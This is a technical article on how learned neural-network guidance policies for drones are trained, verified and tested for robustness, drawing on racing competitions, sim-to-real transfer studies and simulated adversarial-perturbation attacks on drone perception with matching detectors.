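# Verification and robustness guarantees for learned drone guidance policies

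## Learned guidance policies and the meaning of a guarantee

A learned guidance policy is a neural network that turns what a drone senses into flight commands, many times a second. A training procedure sets the network's numerical weights, usually in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, so engineers do not write its rules by hand. Research groups have built such policies for racing, following forest trails and flying along city streets. At a racing championship in 2025, a neural controller beat human world-champion pilots (Verraest, Bahnam et al., *SkyDreamer*, 2025).

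Nobody can tell from a learned policy's weights what the drone will do in a situation that never arose in training. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists poor behaviour in unfamiliar conditions among the well-known weaknesses of learned robot policies. Verification means showing that a policy will satisfy a constraint, which is a condition that must hold throughout a flight, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. Robustness is the degree to which the policy still satisfies the constraint when the wind, the hardware or the surroundings differ from those in training.

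### Training a policy

Most of these policies are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, the network receives an observation and issues a command, the simulator calculates where the drone goes next, and a formula gives the step a score called the reward. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the drone crashes, finishes or reaches a time limit. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to favour commands that led to a higher total reward.

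Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, describe in full how they trained a network to race a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, through gates while avoiding the obstacles between them. The network takes in a 64-by-64-pixel depth image and 17 numbers: the relative positions of the next two gates, the drone's velocity, orientation and turning rates, and a desired speed. It outputs the total thrust and the turning rate about each of three axes. The reward is 0.9 for every metre gained towards the next gate, 5 for passing a gate and −4 for a collision, with smaller terms for jerky commands, closeness to obstacles and where the drone points. Training took 100 million simulated steps per racetrack, in stages: an empty track, then obstacles at low speed, then more obstacles at full speed. When the group trained the policy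 without these stages, it completed none of its ten test laps on any track.

Each round of training placed the obstacles at random, varied the start position by half a metre along each axis, and moved the gates up to a metre sideways. This is a form of domain randomisation, which means drawing the simulator's conditions at random. A policy's training distribution is the range of conditions it meets in training and how often it meets each. Sun and colleagues' policy flew ten clean laps out of ten on each simulated track with two or three obstacles between gates, and seven or eight out of ten with five obstacles. It succeeded in all three trials per track on the real drone, at up to 8 m/s. The policy failed on track layouts that it had not trained on.

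What the algorithm maximises is an average:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over episodes. This expression can discourage collisions by lowering the total reward, but it does not forbid them, and designers disagree about how strongly to discourage them. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, subtracted 500 points for a crash. Verraest and colleagues found that an explicit penalty hindered learning, so they simply ended the episode when the drone hit a gate, which means it loses any rewards it would have earned later. With their discount factor of 0.997 and 90 commands a second, a reward one second ahead keeps about 76% of its weight and a reward ten seconds ahead about 7%, so the drone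 mostly loses the rewards for the next few gates.

The other common method is imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce the commands of a teacher, either an existing controller or a human pilot. The teacher can have more information than the network. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier system whose teacher had full knowledge of the surroundings, while the network had only noisy sensor readings. After training, both methods produce a fixed function from observations to commands, so a verifier can treat them alike. They differ in which situations the network encountered in training, and this matters as soon as the drone goes off course.

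### Which part of flying the network takes over

A conventional drone has a chain of controllers. One chooses the route, the next turns the route into a velocity, another tilts the drone to achieve that velocity, and the last sets the motors. A network can replace any stretch of this chain. The survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) describes systems in which the network only picks waypoints and a separate flight controller flies to them. For networks that work directly from camera images, *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists outputs that range from short trajectories to motor commands. SkyDreamer directly sets the power of all four motors, using a black-and-white mask of the gates, gyroscope readings and the motor speeds.

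Kaufmann and colleagues compared three kinds of output by training the same network on the same observations to produce a velocity, a total thrust with turning rates, or a separate thrust for each rotor. In a simulator identical to the training one, on the fastest test course, the rotor-level policies strayed from the path by 9 cm on average, the thrust-and-rates policies by 12 cm and the velocity policies by nearly 2 m. The group then tested policies trained with randomised mass, inertia and drag in a simulator with a more accurate model of the air forces and a 20-millisecond delay. The rotor-level policies crashed on all four fast courses, while the error of the thrust-and-rates policies on the fastest one rose only to 15 cm. The real drone had a communication delay of 60 milliseconds, and the group could not deploy the rotor-level policies on it.

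The level at which a policy issues commands determines what else the verification must include. A proof about a policy that outputs velocities has to account for the conventional controllers beneath it. If the policy drives the motors directly, the proof can omit those controllers, but motor lag and delay fully affect the result.

### Feedback, and how small errors grow

Unlike an image classifier, a guidance policy affects its own next input, because its command moves the drone and the drone's new position determines the next observation. The policy and the drone's physics therefore form a closed loop. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) conclude in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can withstand small disturbances at every step and still violate a safety condition, because the errors add up over a long flight.

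A drone flying at 10 m/s with a steady heading error of two degrees drifts sideways by 35 cm each second, so after three seconds it is about a metre off its line. If the training flights rarely strayed that far, the network is now working out of distribution, on inputs that almost never appeared in training. Its next command may be worse than the last and carry the drone further off course. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has some protection because it made its own mistakes in the simulator and practised recovering from them, though only from mistakes that the simulator's physics allowed. A policy trained by imitation has less, because a good teacher seldom makes large errors and its flights therefore contain few examples of recovery.

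*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) cites a series of studies in which small uncertainties absent from training substantially degraded learned policies.

### A drone braking before a wall

A simple case gives these ideas numbers. A drone flies at 10 m/s towards a wall, and its policy starts to brake 11.5 m away. For a delay of τ seconds nothing happens, and the drone covers 10τ metres. Then it slows at a constant a m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v²/2a metres, which at 10 m/s is 50/a. The distance needed is therefore

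10τ + 50/a metres.

With a = 5 m/s² and no delay, the drone needs 10 m and stops with 1.5 m to spare. Kaufmann and colleagues' 60 ms delay would use up 0.6 m of that margin. At the same deceleration, the drone can stop in time with a delay of up to 0.15 s. With no delay, it must brake at about 4.35 m/s² or more. The formula omits many effects. For instance, a real quadrotor has to tilt backwards before it can brake, and τ can account for this only roughly.

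### Three readings of "avoids the wall"

The claim that a policy satisfies a constraint can mean three different things, which *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) arranges as levels of safety. Let xₜ be the drone's state at step t, S the set of safe states (here, everything short of the wall), and c(xₜ) a cost that is zero inside S and positive outside it.

The weakest reading is low expected cost:

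E[ Σₜ c(xₜ) ] ≤ d

The average total cost per flight stays below a limit d. A penalty in the reward is even weaker, because it pushes the average down without setting a limit.

Next comes low probability of violation:

P( xₜ ∈ S for every t ) ≥ 1 − δ

At least a share 1 − δ of flights stay safe from beginning to end, under a stated distribution of conditions.

The strongest is the worst-case reading:

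xₜ ∈ S for every t, for every start x₀ in X₀ and every disturbance w in W

X₀ and W are sets that the analyst names in advance, and no probabilities appear.

A braking policy can satisfy the expected-cost reading but fail the worst-case one. Suppose the drone decelerates at 5 m/s² and the delay is 0.1 s in 99% of flights and 0.2 s in the other 1%. With the shorter delay, the drone needs 11 m and stops in time, but with the longer one it needs 12 m and hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s. If a collision costs 1, the expected cost is 0.01, which is within a limit of, say, 0.05. The probability reading holds for δ = 0.01 and fails for δ = 0.001. The worst-case reading fails for any set W that contains the longer delay, even if that delay occurred only once in a million flights.

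A policy can also meet a limit on average harm while doing much more harm in some episodes than in others. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem in which an agent can go left any number of times before it goes right, and each move left adds one unit of reward and one of damage. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy does exactly 5 units in every episode. If damage must only average at most 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn. Its average damage is exactly 5, but about a third of its episodes (a fraction of (5/6)⁶) end with more than 5 units.

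The readings are related. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected cost, so a tight enough limit on expected cost also limits the probability. But a low probability of violation does not guarantee a low expected cost. A drone that spends 200 steps inside the forbidden margin in 1% of its flights has a violation probability of 1% and an expected cost of 2. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, that a suitable cost can imply the probabilistic constraint although the two formulations are not equivalent. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) argues that methods built on expected cost often struggle to enforce a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe region.

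Brunke and colleagues define the probabilistic guarantee for each time step, whereas *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines it for the whole flight. At 30 commands a second, a ten-second flight has 300 steps. If each step were safe with probability 99% and failures were independent, only about 5% of flights would be safe throughout. Failures in a real flight are not independent, but the probability that each step is safe can still be much higher than the probability that the whole flight is.

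*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant in which the limit on cost must hold with probability one. Even this requirement depends on the distribution, because a policy that exceeds the limit under a 0.2 s delay can still meet it if the distribution never produces that delay. A worst-case guarantee covers the delay whenever it belongs to the named set.

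Most research on safe reinforcement learning aims for weak guarantees. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the majority of it encourages safety through the training objective. This can be reasonable while a policy explores in simulation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints for collisions and other cases where a single violation is catastrophic, but notes that they require an accurate model and make behaviour more cautious than the task needs.

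### The four parts of a guarantee

One guarantee for the braking drone is that *in a model with a pure delay followed by constant deceleration, a drone approaching at 10 m/s is certain to stop before the wall for every delay up to 0.1 s and every deceleration of at least 5 m/s².* To prove this, it is enough to check the longest delay and the weakest braking, where the drone needs the most distance to stop, 11 m. The guarantee includes a property, a set of conditions, a model of the drone and a strength, and a reader needs all four to know what it covers.

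The property may concern a single decision or a whole flight. Marzari and colleagues give an example of each for a robot that has to steer round obstacles. In the single-decision version, the network never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor noise within a stated bound. In the whole-flight version, no trajectory from a given set of starting states reaches a collision. A policy can satisfy a single-decision property and still crash. The braking policy commands full braking at every distance below 11.5 m, but with a delay of 0.2 s the drone still hits the wall.

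The conditions matter in combination. The drone stops in time with a delay of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s², or with no delay and 4.5 m/s², but with both the delay and the weaker braking it needs 12.1 m and crashes. A set of conditions can also be too wide for any policy to handle. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an early test of a learned flight controller, in which a simulated drone started 100 times from random orientations and speeds. It touched the ground in 4% of the runs, compared with 71% for a conventional controller. Recovery was impossible from some of those starts, such as upside down at full downward speed, so a worst-case guarantee would have to exclude them.

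A sound argument can fail to apply to the real aircraft if its model is inaccurate. Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees can only derive from the assumptions built into the formal problem. When Kaufmann and colleagues flew their policies on a real quadrotor, tracking errors were larger than in their best simulator. They attributed this mainly to effects the simulator lacked: falling battery voltage, an imperfect map from motor command to thrust, and slightly uneven mass. A proof in that simulator would not have covered any of these effects.

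Finally, the strength of a guarantee is either certainty or a probability, and a probability estimated from trials also needs a stated confidence. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks for simulated testing: finding a disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Only the third produces a figure that could serve as the strength of a guarantee. A search can show that a policy fails in some case, but if it finds no failure, one may still exist among the cases it did not try.

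## Flights outside the training conditions

A real flight tests a policy with the actual motors, battery and air instead of a model of them. The conditions always differ somewhat from those in training, because no simulator reproduces a drone exactly. Engineers call the difference between a drone's behaviour in the simulator and in the air the sim-to-real gap. Several research groups have deliberately widened this gap by moving a policy to another drone, draining the battery, removing parts, adding weight or putting other aircraft on the track.

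### One network on two drones

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained networks to race a 3-inch and a 5-inch quadrotor around a figure-eight track with seven gates. The smaller drone has about half the thrust for its weight, and its motors spin 50% faster but have less than half the effect on pitch. Each network received the drone's state from a motion-capture system and set the power of all four motors 1,000 times a second. The reward was the distance gained towards the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast turning and 10 points for a collision.

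The group fitted a simulator to each of two drones using data from manual flights, then trained four networks per drone. One trained on exactly the fitted values. The other three trained with each value randomly varied by up to 10%, 20% and 30%, respectively. A ninth, "general" network trained on ranges wide enough to include both drones.

Each tuned network made three 12-second flights on its own drone, and the general network made three on each drone, for 30 flights in all. The battery was full for the first flight of each set and nearly empty for the third. The group also replayed every flight in the simulator from the same starting conditions. The rewards below are averages over three flights.

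| Randomisation in training | 3-inch drone: gates passed per flight | 3-inch drone: real reward (simulated) | 5-inch drone: gates passed per flight | 5-inch drone: real reward (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General network | 31, 31, 31 | 49.3 (69.8) | 46, 46, 46 | 61.1 (77.5) |
| 30% | 37, 37, 37 | 53.6 (60.6) | 42, 42, 41 | 62.9 (74.1) |
| 20% | 36, 35, 35 | 55.6 (69.7) | 48, 49, 48 | 71.3 (89.6) |
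| 10% | 39, 39, 38 | 59.7 (78.0) | 46, 47, 46 | 72.2 (95.4) |
| None | 5, 5, 7 | 8.1 (80.9) | 8, 13, 8 | 13.0 (99.3) |

The two networks trained without randomisation earned the highest rewards in simulation and by far the lowest in real flight. Ferede and colleagues write that these drones no longer passed through the gates, although their own figures show 5 to 13 gates passed per flight. All six flights, on two different drones, went poorly, so these networks almost certainly did not transfer from simulation.

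Among the tuned networks that transferred, those trained with less randomisation earned a higher real reward but showed a larger gap between simulated and real reward. On the 3-inch drone, the real reward was 88% of the simulated one with 30% randomisation, 80% with 20% and 77% with 10%. The 10% networks had the highest real reward on both drones, but on the 5-inch drone the 20% network passed about two more gates per flight than the 10% network. Some of these differences may come from chance in training, since there was only one network for each level.

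As the battery drained between the first flight and the third, the reward of every network trained with randomisation changed by less than 2%. But three successful flights are weak evidence of reliability, since a policy that fails one flight in five still completes three in a row about half the time.

The general network's flights show that one fixed network can control two very different drones. Neither drone was outside its training distribution, however, because the group had chosen the ranges to include both. For a drone that lies outside the ranges, the evidence comes from simulation. Ferede and colleagues ran every network 1,000 times in the simulator of each drone and recorded how often it crashed:

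| Network | Crashes in the 3-inch simulator | Crashes in the 5-inch simulator |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 3-inch, 30% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| 3-inch, 20% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 3-inch, 10% | 0.3% | 100% |
| 3-inch, none | 0.6% | 100% |
| 5-inch, 30% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 5-inch, 20% | 100% | 0.3% |
| 5-inch, 10% | 100% | 1.5% |
| 5-inch, none | 100% | 2.0% |

Even 30% randomisation did not help a network fly the other drone, because the two drones' randomisation ranges did not overlap. The table also shows that a low crash rate in simulation does not guarantee successful real flights. The 3-inch network trained without randomisation crashed in only 0.6% of its simulated runs but failed in all three of its real flights.

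### Policies that transferred without randomisation

Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result in *Crazyflow*. Crazyflow is a simulator built mainly for Crazyflies, research drones that weigh around 40 g. They used it to train a network, without randomising the physics, to follow a path that repeats every 5.5 seconds. Over five real flights, the drone's average tracking error was 14.7 mm.

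The group then flew the same network under four other conditions: on a different drone from the one whose measurements they used to build the simulator, with a low battery, with one propeller guard missing, and with 11 g of added weight, about 25% of the drone's mass. The error stayed low in most cases. It rose with the added weight, but the drone remained stable and still followed the path much better than with a conventional controller. The conventional controller's error also grew considerably under these changes, which suggests that part of the network's increase came from a harder task rather than a weakness in the network. In the low-battery test, the drone's own software helped by compensating for the falling voltage.

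In another experiment, the group threw a drone into the air and, while it was still moving, trained a network in 0.37 seconds to stabilise it before it hit the ground. The network, which was also trained without randomised physics, controlled the rotors directly and stabilised the drone in 17 of 20 throws. With one propeller guard missing and a lighter battery, it succeeded in 16 of 20. A difference of one throw is too small to show whether the changes mattered.

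Ferede and colleagues' networks failed without randomisation and Schuck and colleagues' did not, but the tasks were very different. Schuck and colleagues' Crazyflie followed a fixed path at a fixed pace, and its reward penalised sudden changes of command and commands far from those needed to hover, so training favoured gentle flying. Ferede and colleagues' racing reward favoured speed and had only a small penalty for fast turning.

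Training for speed pushes a policy towards the limits of the motors. A drone that already uses all its thrust in a turn has none left to correct errors, so it runs wide if the real motors are slightly weaker than the simulated ones. Training on a single exact model does not reward a network for keeping thrust in reserve, but randomised training does, because the simulated motors are weaker in some episodes.

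The accuracy of the simulator matters too. Schuck and colleagues flew the same conventional controller in Crazyflow and on the real drone. For the brushless Crazyflie that later flew the learned policy, the simulated and real trajectories differed by 34 mm on the 5.5-second path. Crazyflow models effects that other simulators leave out, such as the twisting force on the body when a rotor speeds up. In two simulators without this effect, a Crazyflie crashed on a fast circle that the real drone completed. Ferede and colleagues also modelled this force, but they did not measure their simulator's accuracy in the same way, so the two simulators cannot be ranked directly.

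The networks also gave different kinds of command. The tracking network set the Crazyflie's tilt and total thrust, and a conventional controller adjusted the rotors to match. That controller can correct some of the error from a missing guard or an uneven motor before it affects the flight path. Ferede and colleagues' networks commanded the motors directly, without a controller in between. Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison of command levels also suggests that direct motor control is less robust, since their rotor-level policies were the ones that crashed when the simulator changed.

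The command level cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks in the throwing experiment also drove the rotors directly and usually succeeded. Neither group varied the task, the simulator, the command level and the use of the motors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. Whether a policy needs randomised training depends on the combination of these factors, so a good result without it for a small drone on a gentle path does not justify skipping it for a drone that flies at its limits.

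### Racing against unfamiliar opponents

Other aircraft block a drone's way and disturb the air around it. Swift, a racing drone described in *Nature* in 2023, was the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races. It flew on an indoor track at up to about 22 m/s (Bahnam, Ferede et al., *MonoRace*, 2026). But Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues point out in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that Swift led from start to finish in every race it completed. A drone in front has almost no risk of hitting its only opponent, so these wins provide little evidence about flying close to others.

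Geles and colleagues trained a policy in simulated four-drone races. Its opponents were earlier versions of itself three-quarters of the time, and otherwise came from a fixed pool of 20 policies, including some that had trained alone and ignored other drones. The simulator varied thrust, torque, drag and inertia by up to 10% and mass by up to 5%, and it delayed commands by up to 40 milliseconds. It also varied the starting position by up to 0.5 m horizontally and 0.3 m vertically, the starting speed by up to 0.5 m/s along each axis, the tilt by up to 20 degrees and the turning rates by up to 25 degrees a second.

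The real races covered three laps, or 21 gates, at up to 22 m/s. The human opponent was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion. "Completion" is the average share of the race that a drone flew before a collision ended its flight.

| Race | Flights by the policy | Policy's completion | Schaepper's completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13 | 100% | 100% (10 flights) |
| Two learned policies | 6 | 100% | – |
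| Three learned policies | 9 | 100% | – |
| Four learned policies | 12 | 90.87% | – |
| One policy against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53.33% (5 flights) |
| Three policies against Schaepper | 12 | 91.67% | 58.33% (4 flights) |

The average completion of 91.67% is the share of gates passed, not of flights finished. Across the 12 flights, the drones missed 21 of 252 gates. One drone crashing at the start could account for all 21, as could several drones crashing late in the race. For a safety case, the number of crashes matters more than the distance flown before them. In one of these races, two of the autonomous drones collided with each other.

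The policy did not race human pilots in training, yet its results against Schaepper are encouraging. However, they come from only nine races, and he was usually behind, so they provide little evidence of how the policy handles an unpredictable human directly ahead. In the one-against-one races, the autonomous drone and Schaepper's aircraft touched once in mid-air, but the autonomous drone finished every race.

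The group tested many more opponents in simulation. Four policies that had trained together avoided almost every collision when they raced each other, because each had settled on a slightly different line round the track. When copies of one of these policies raced each other, the completion rate fell to about 60%. The policies had learned to avoid their training partners but not other drones in general. Policies that had trained alone did worse still, with an 85% probability of a collision at the first gate when four were on the track.

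Geles and colleagues' main policy completed about 90% of the distance in simulated races between four copies of itself, the number it had trained with, but 56% with eight copies. Averaged over races with one to eight drones, it crashed in 23.30% of cases, compared with 77.99% for policies trained alone. Variety among the training opponents helped, but performance still fell steadily as the number of drones rose above four.

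Downwash, the air that a drone's rotors push downwards, can disturb another drone flying behind and below. Geles and colleagues had two drones fly in circles, with the lower one half a metre below the other and starting slightly later, and recorded 15 flights for each arrangement. A policy trained without simulated downwash held its height well when alone but not when it followed the other drone. A policy trained with even a rough model of downwash kept its height and sped up to get out of the disturbed air.

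### Crashes at competitions

Competition organisers choose the hall and the track, so teams control the conditions less than they do in their own laboratory. In April 2025, Delft University of Technology's MonoRace won both the time trial and the knockout against human pilots at the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League's drone event. Its guidance policy is a small network that sends commands to the four motors 500 times a second. Separate software estimates the drone's position and speed from one camera and motion sensors, and passes that estimate to the network.

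The team brought several networks, most trained with 40% or 50% randomisation of most physical values. The most reliable one completed 38 of 43 flights (88.4%). Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the five failures to development work or hardware. Excluding such failures is reasonable when judging how well the network steers, but not when estimating how often the whole aircraft will crash.

The network that won the time trial was faster and completed five of its seven flights. Both crashes began with errors from the accelerometer, a motion sensor that cannot measure more than 16 times the acceleration of gravity. Hard turns and vibration exceeded that limit, making the sensor's readings, and therefore the estimate of the drone's position, badly wrong. The team then changed the software to replace such readings with values calculated from a model of the drone. The network completed all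 three flights after that change.

The camera also failed because its long cables bent under hard acceleration and picked up interference, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone completed the full course with half of its images corrupted. Two of the ten flights ended in crashes, one after the camera stopped working altogether and the other with 75% of the images corrupted. In the second case, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable image and passed one gate before it hit the next.

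Simulation had not predicted these crashes. Bahnam and colleagues simulated 100 runs of each network, varying physical values by up to 30%, and each network succeeded in about 90% of them. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator left out errors in the position estimate. Guido de Croon, one of the developers, confirmed in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that training did not simulate vision and gave the network an estimated state directly. The randomisation covered motors, drag and inertia, but the crashes with a known cause came from sensors.

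The randomisation seems to have worked well for the physics it covered. On the fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds differed widely from the simulator's standard values, at times by more than 30%, and the drone still finished. A flight record like this can establish that the policy coped with that particular combination of errors on that track, but not how much larger the errors could have been.

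A drone can also win a race without flying safely. The organisers' results show no finishing time for either the Delft drone or its human opponent in the knockout final. In a separate race with four drones, the Delft drone caught up with slower ones and flew into one of them because it could not detect other aircraft. Human opponents also affected other designs. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entry at the same event, which passed all 22 gates in each round of the time trial but only 8 against a human pilot.

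In the A2RL Drone Championship of January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim narrowly beat an autonomous drone in a best-of-nine final, according to the organisers' press release, ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). The drone belonged to TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The team had also set the fastest autonomous lap. Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that the score was four wins each when the autonomous drone hit a gate in the deciding race and could not recover. In a race between four autonomous drones, two hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course and only one finished.

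Aisha AlShehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told Khaleej Times that lighting absent from training can affect the camera, and that turbulence from a nearby drone can disturb the sensors until the aircraft loses control. Both conditions are outside the training distribution, but the team's drone may not have used a learned guidance policy. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone et al., 2025) describes an earlier racing drone from the same institute that used neural networks only to find the gates. A conventional controller flew the drone, calculating each command from a physical model. If the team still used that design in January, the crash in the final is evidence about learned vision, not learned guidance. The published results list winners and lap times but don't count all the flights and crashes, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

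## Simulated disturbances and attacks

A crash at a race can have several causes at once, but in simulation researchers can change one condition, keep the rest fixed and repeat the flight as often as they like. The way they choose the conditions affects what they learn. Some draw wind, motor faults or sensor noise at random from a stated range and count how often the policy succeeds. Others simulate an attack by calculating small changes to the sensor readings that make the network output the wrong command. A third group uses falsification, in which an algorithm searches for a complete flight that breaks a stated constraint.

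### Gusts and a weak motor

*A Few Lessons Learned in Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Control* (Bernini, Bessa and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of random disturbances in attitude control, a level below guidance. The group trained networks, without faults or wind, to make a simulated Crazyflie turn at a requested rate about each axis. They then tested the networks separately with one motor's maximum power limited to between 80% and 100% of normal, and with gusts of up to 10 m/s from a random direction.

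To score the flights, the group wrote its requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for how a signal must behave over time. One rule concerns overshoot. For 0.25 seconds after the target turning rate q steps up to a new value, the actual rate x may exceed it by at most 10% of the step. The notation yields a margin as well as a pass or fail:

margin = 0.1 × step − max(x − q) over the first 0.25 s

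For a step of 0.4 radians a second, the overshoot limit is 0.04. A drone that overshoots by 0.03 passes with a margin of 0.01, and one that overshoots by 0.06 fails with a margin of −0.02. Two more rules require the drone to come within 5% of the target in half a second and to stay within 5% of the step size between 0.25 and 0.5 seconds.

The table gives the share of targets for which each controller met each rule, over 100 flights of 20 seconds. The last column gives the largest offset from the target in each flight, as a percentage of the step, averaged over the flights. The conventional controller is the faster of two that the group tested.

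| Controller | Test condition | Reached target in time | Stayed close | Limited overshoot | Largest offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Normal | 97.4% | 99.5% | 96.6% | 2.4% |
| Network | Gusts | 98.5% | 97.4% | 98.5% | 6.8% |
| Network | Weak motor | 94.2% | 81.6% | 92.9% | 145.9% |
| Network trained with gusts | Gusts | 97.7% | 89.6% | 93.0% | 13.9% |
| Network trained with weak motor | Weak motor | 90.9% | 79.0% | 90.5% | 164.3% |
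| Conventional | Normal | 70.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 25.3% |
| Conventional | Gusts | 70.3% | 0.7% | 100% | 24.3% |
| Conventional | Weak motor | 58.2% | 2.9% | 94.0% | 129.4% |

Gusts made little difference to the network. Bernini and colleagues write that a partial motor failure also caused very little degradation, but the last column does not support this. In a typical flight with a weak motor, the network's largest error in turning rate was about one and a half times the size of the requested step. The share of targets that pass a rule can stay high even when the largest error, which determines whether a constraint holds, grows sharply.

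The network still met the first two rules far more often than the conventional controller did. But the conventional controller almost never stayed close enough to the target even in normal flight, so its results on that rule cannot measure how much the weak motor harmed it.

The networks trained with gusts or a weak motor scored slightly worse under those conditions than the network trained without them, even though they also received the strength of the disturbance as an input. The group could not fully explain this, but suggests that ordinary training, which started from a wide range of states, had already covered many of the states that a fault produces. The extra inputs, seven in the gust version, may also have made learning harder.

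Only 9 of about 5,000 networks met the group's specifications. Many showed brief spikes in their response, which the group attributes to spurious correlations, links between input and output that do not reflect the physics. In *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, a longer version of the study, Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021) report such correlations in every attitude controller they trained.

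### Small changes chosen to mislead the network

Random noise rarely produces the change a network is most sensitive to. Someone with a copy of the network can calculate such a change, because the calculation used to adjust the weights in training also shows how the command depends on each pixel. Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022) applied this method to drone guidance in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and say they were the first to do so.

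Their policy flew a simulated quadrotor through an obstacle course. It set the forward speed and turning rate from depth images and the distance and bearing to the goal. The attack altered only the depth images, by amounts that are hard to see. A single altered image did little harm because the drone recovered, so the group attacked for five steps in a row, starting at random moments.

Course completion fell from 97% without the attack to 35% with it, but part of this fall came from a second change. In the 97% runs, a separate formula turned the drone away from nearby obstacles. The group switched this formula off in the attacked runs to represent a drone that could no longer identify obstacles. With neither the formula nor the attack, completion was 80%, so the attack itself accounts for about 45 of the 62 percentage points lost.

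The attack's effect depended on the drone's distance from the obstacle. At three metres, the attack changed the turning command by about 25 degrees a second. At two metres, where the network was making sharper turns, the change was more than 50. At one metre, the obstacle filled the image and the attack had no effect. Even at its most effective setting, the attack changed the command by 30 degrees a second or more in only about 61% of cases, partly because the network still received the correct bearing to the goal.

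Hickling and colleagues also built two detectors that monitor how much each part of the input contributes to the command. An attack shifts these contributions even when the image looks normal. One detector examined the contribution of every pixel and correctly classified 80% of a test set of 1,000 altered and 1,000 unaltered images, but it needed more than 13 seconds per decision, far too slow for flight. The other followed 48 values inside the network over ten steps. It was right 90–91% of the time and took about 0.02 seconds.

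These accuracy figures combine missed attacks with false alarms, and the group does not publish separate rates. For a detector in regular use, the false-alarm rate matters most. Suppose the faster detector misclassifies 10% of altered images and 10% of unaltered ones, and an attacker alters one image in 1,000. Among 100,000 images, the detector would catch 90 of the 100 altered ones and raise 9,990 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real, and in the group's scheme the drone stops at every alarm.

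The test also used the same kind of attack that the detectors were trained on, and the group left attacks on the detectors to future work. A detector does not make the policy less sensitive to changes in its input. To rule out misleading changes of a given size, engineers would need a proof that no input change of that size alters the command.

### Defences tested on a different attack

Engineers can also train a policy to resist perturbations by exposing it to them, but a real attacker or a faulty sensor may produce a kind that was not used in training. Two studies from Cranfield University test whether the policy resists those too. In both, a simulated drone flies to a goal past moving obstacles, which represent other aircraft. The policy network adjusts three settings in a formula that steers the drone round obstacles as water flows round a stone. The simulator treats the drone as a moving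 point, without tilt or motor lag, so the results concern only the choice of route.

In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) used a form of worst-case training to produce four policies, with an adversary controlling 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of each command. They added an ordinary policy and a rule that switches between the five, favouring the policy whose estimates of future reward change least under attack.

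The group then altered the drone's observations with calculated perturbations while it flew past four obstacles. Over 100 flights, the switching system earned about 50% more reward on average than the methods it was compared with. It completed about 5% more flights without a conflict (coming too close to an obstacle) than a policy from adversarial training, and about 10% more than another robust method. The method of calculating the perturbations was new to the system, but the conflict tests used strengths of 2.0 and 2.5, which were within the 0.5 to 2.5 range the group had used to tune the switching rule.

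A separate test used spoofing, in which false satellite signals give the drone a wrong position. This was a new kind of disturbance, and the switching system again earned the highest reward. But Panda and Guo report only rewards for this test, and a high reward can come from a short route as well as from safe distances. The disturbance was also mild, shifting the position by 0.04 to 0.06 units, while the protected zone around the drone had a radius of 1.5 units.

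They call the system antifragile, meaning that it improves under attack. They prove that a lower limit on the expected reward rises over time and conclude that the reward itself must rise. This does not follow, because a lower limit can rise while the quantity above it falls. The argument better supports a weaker claim, that the rule settles on the most suitable of its five policies if the attack stays the same for long enough.

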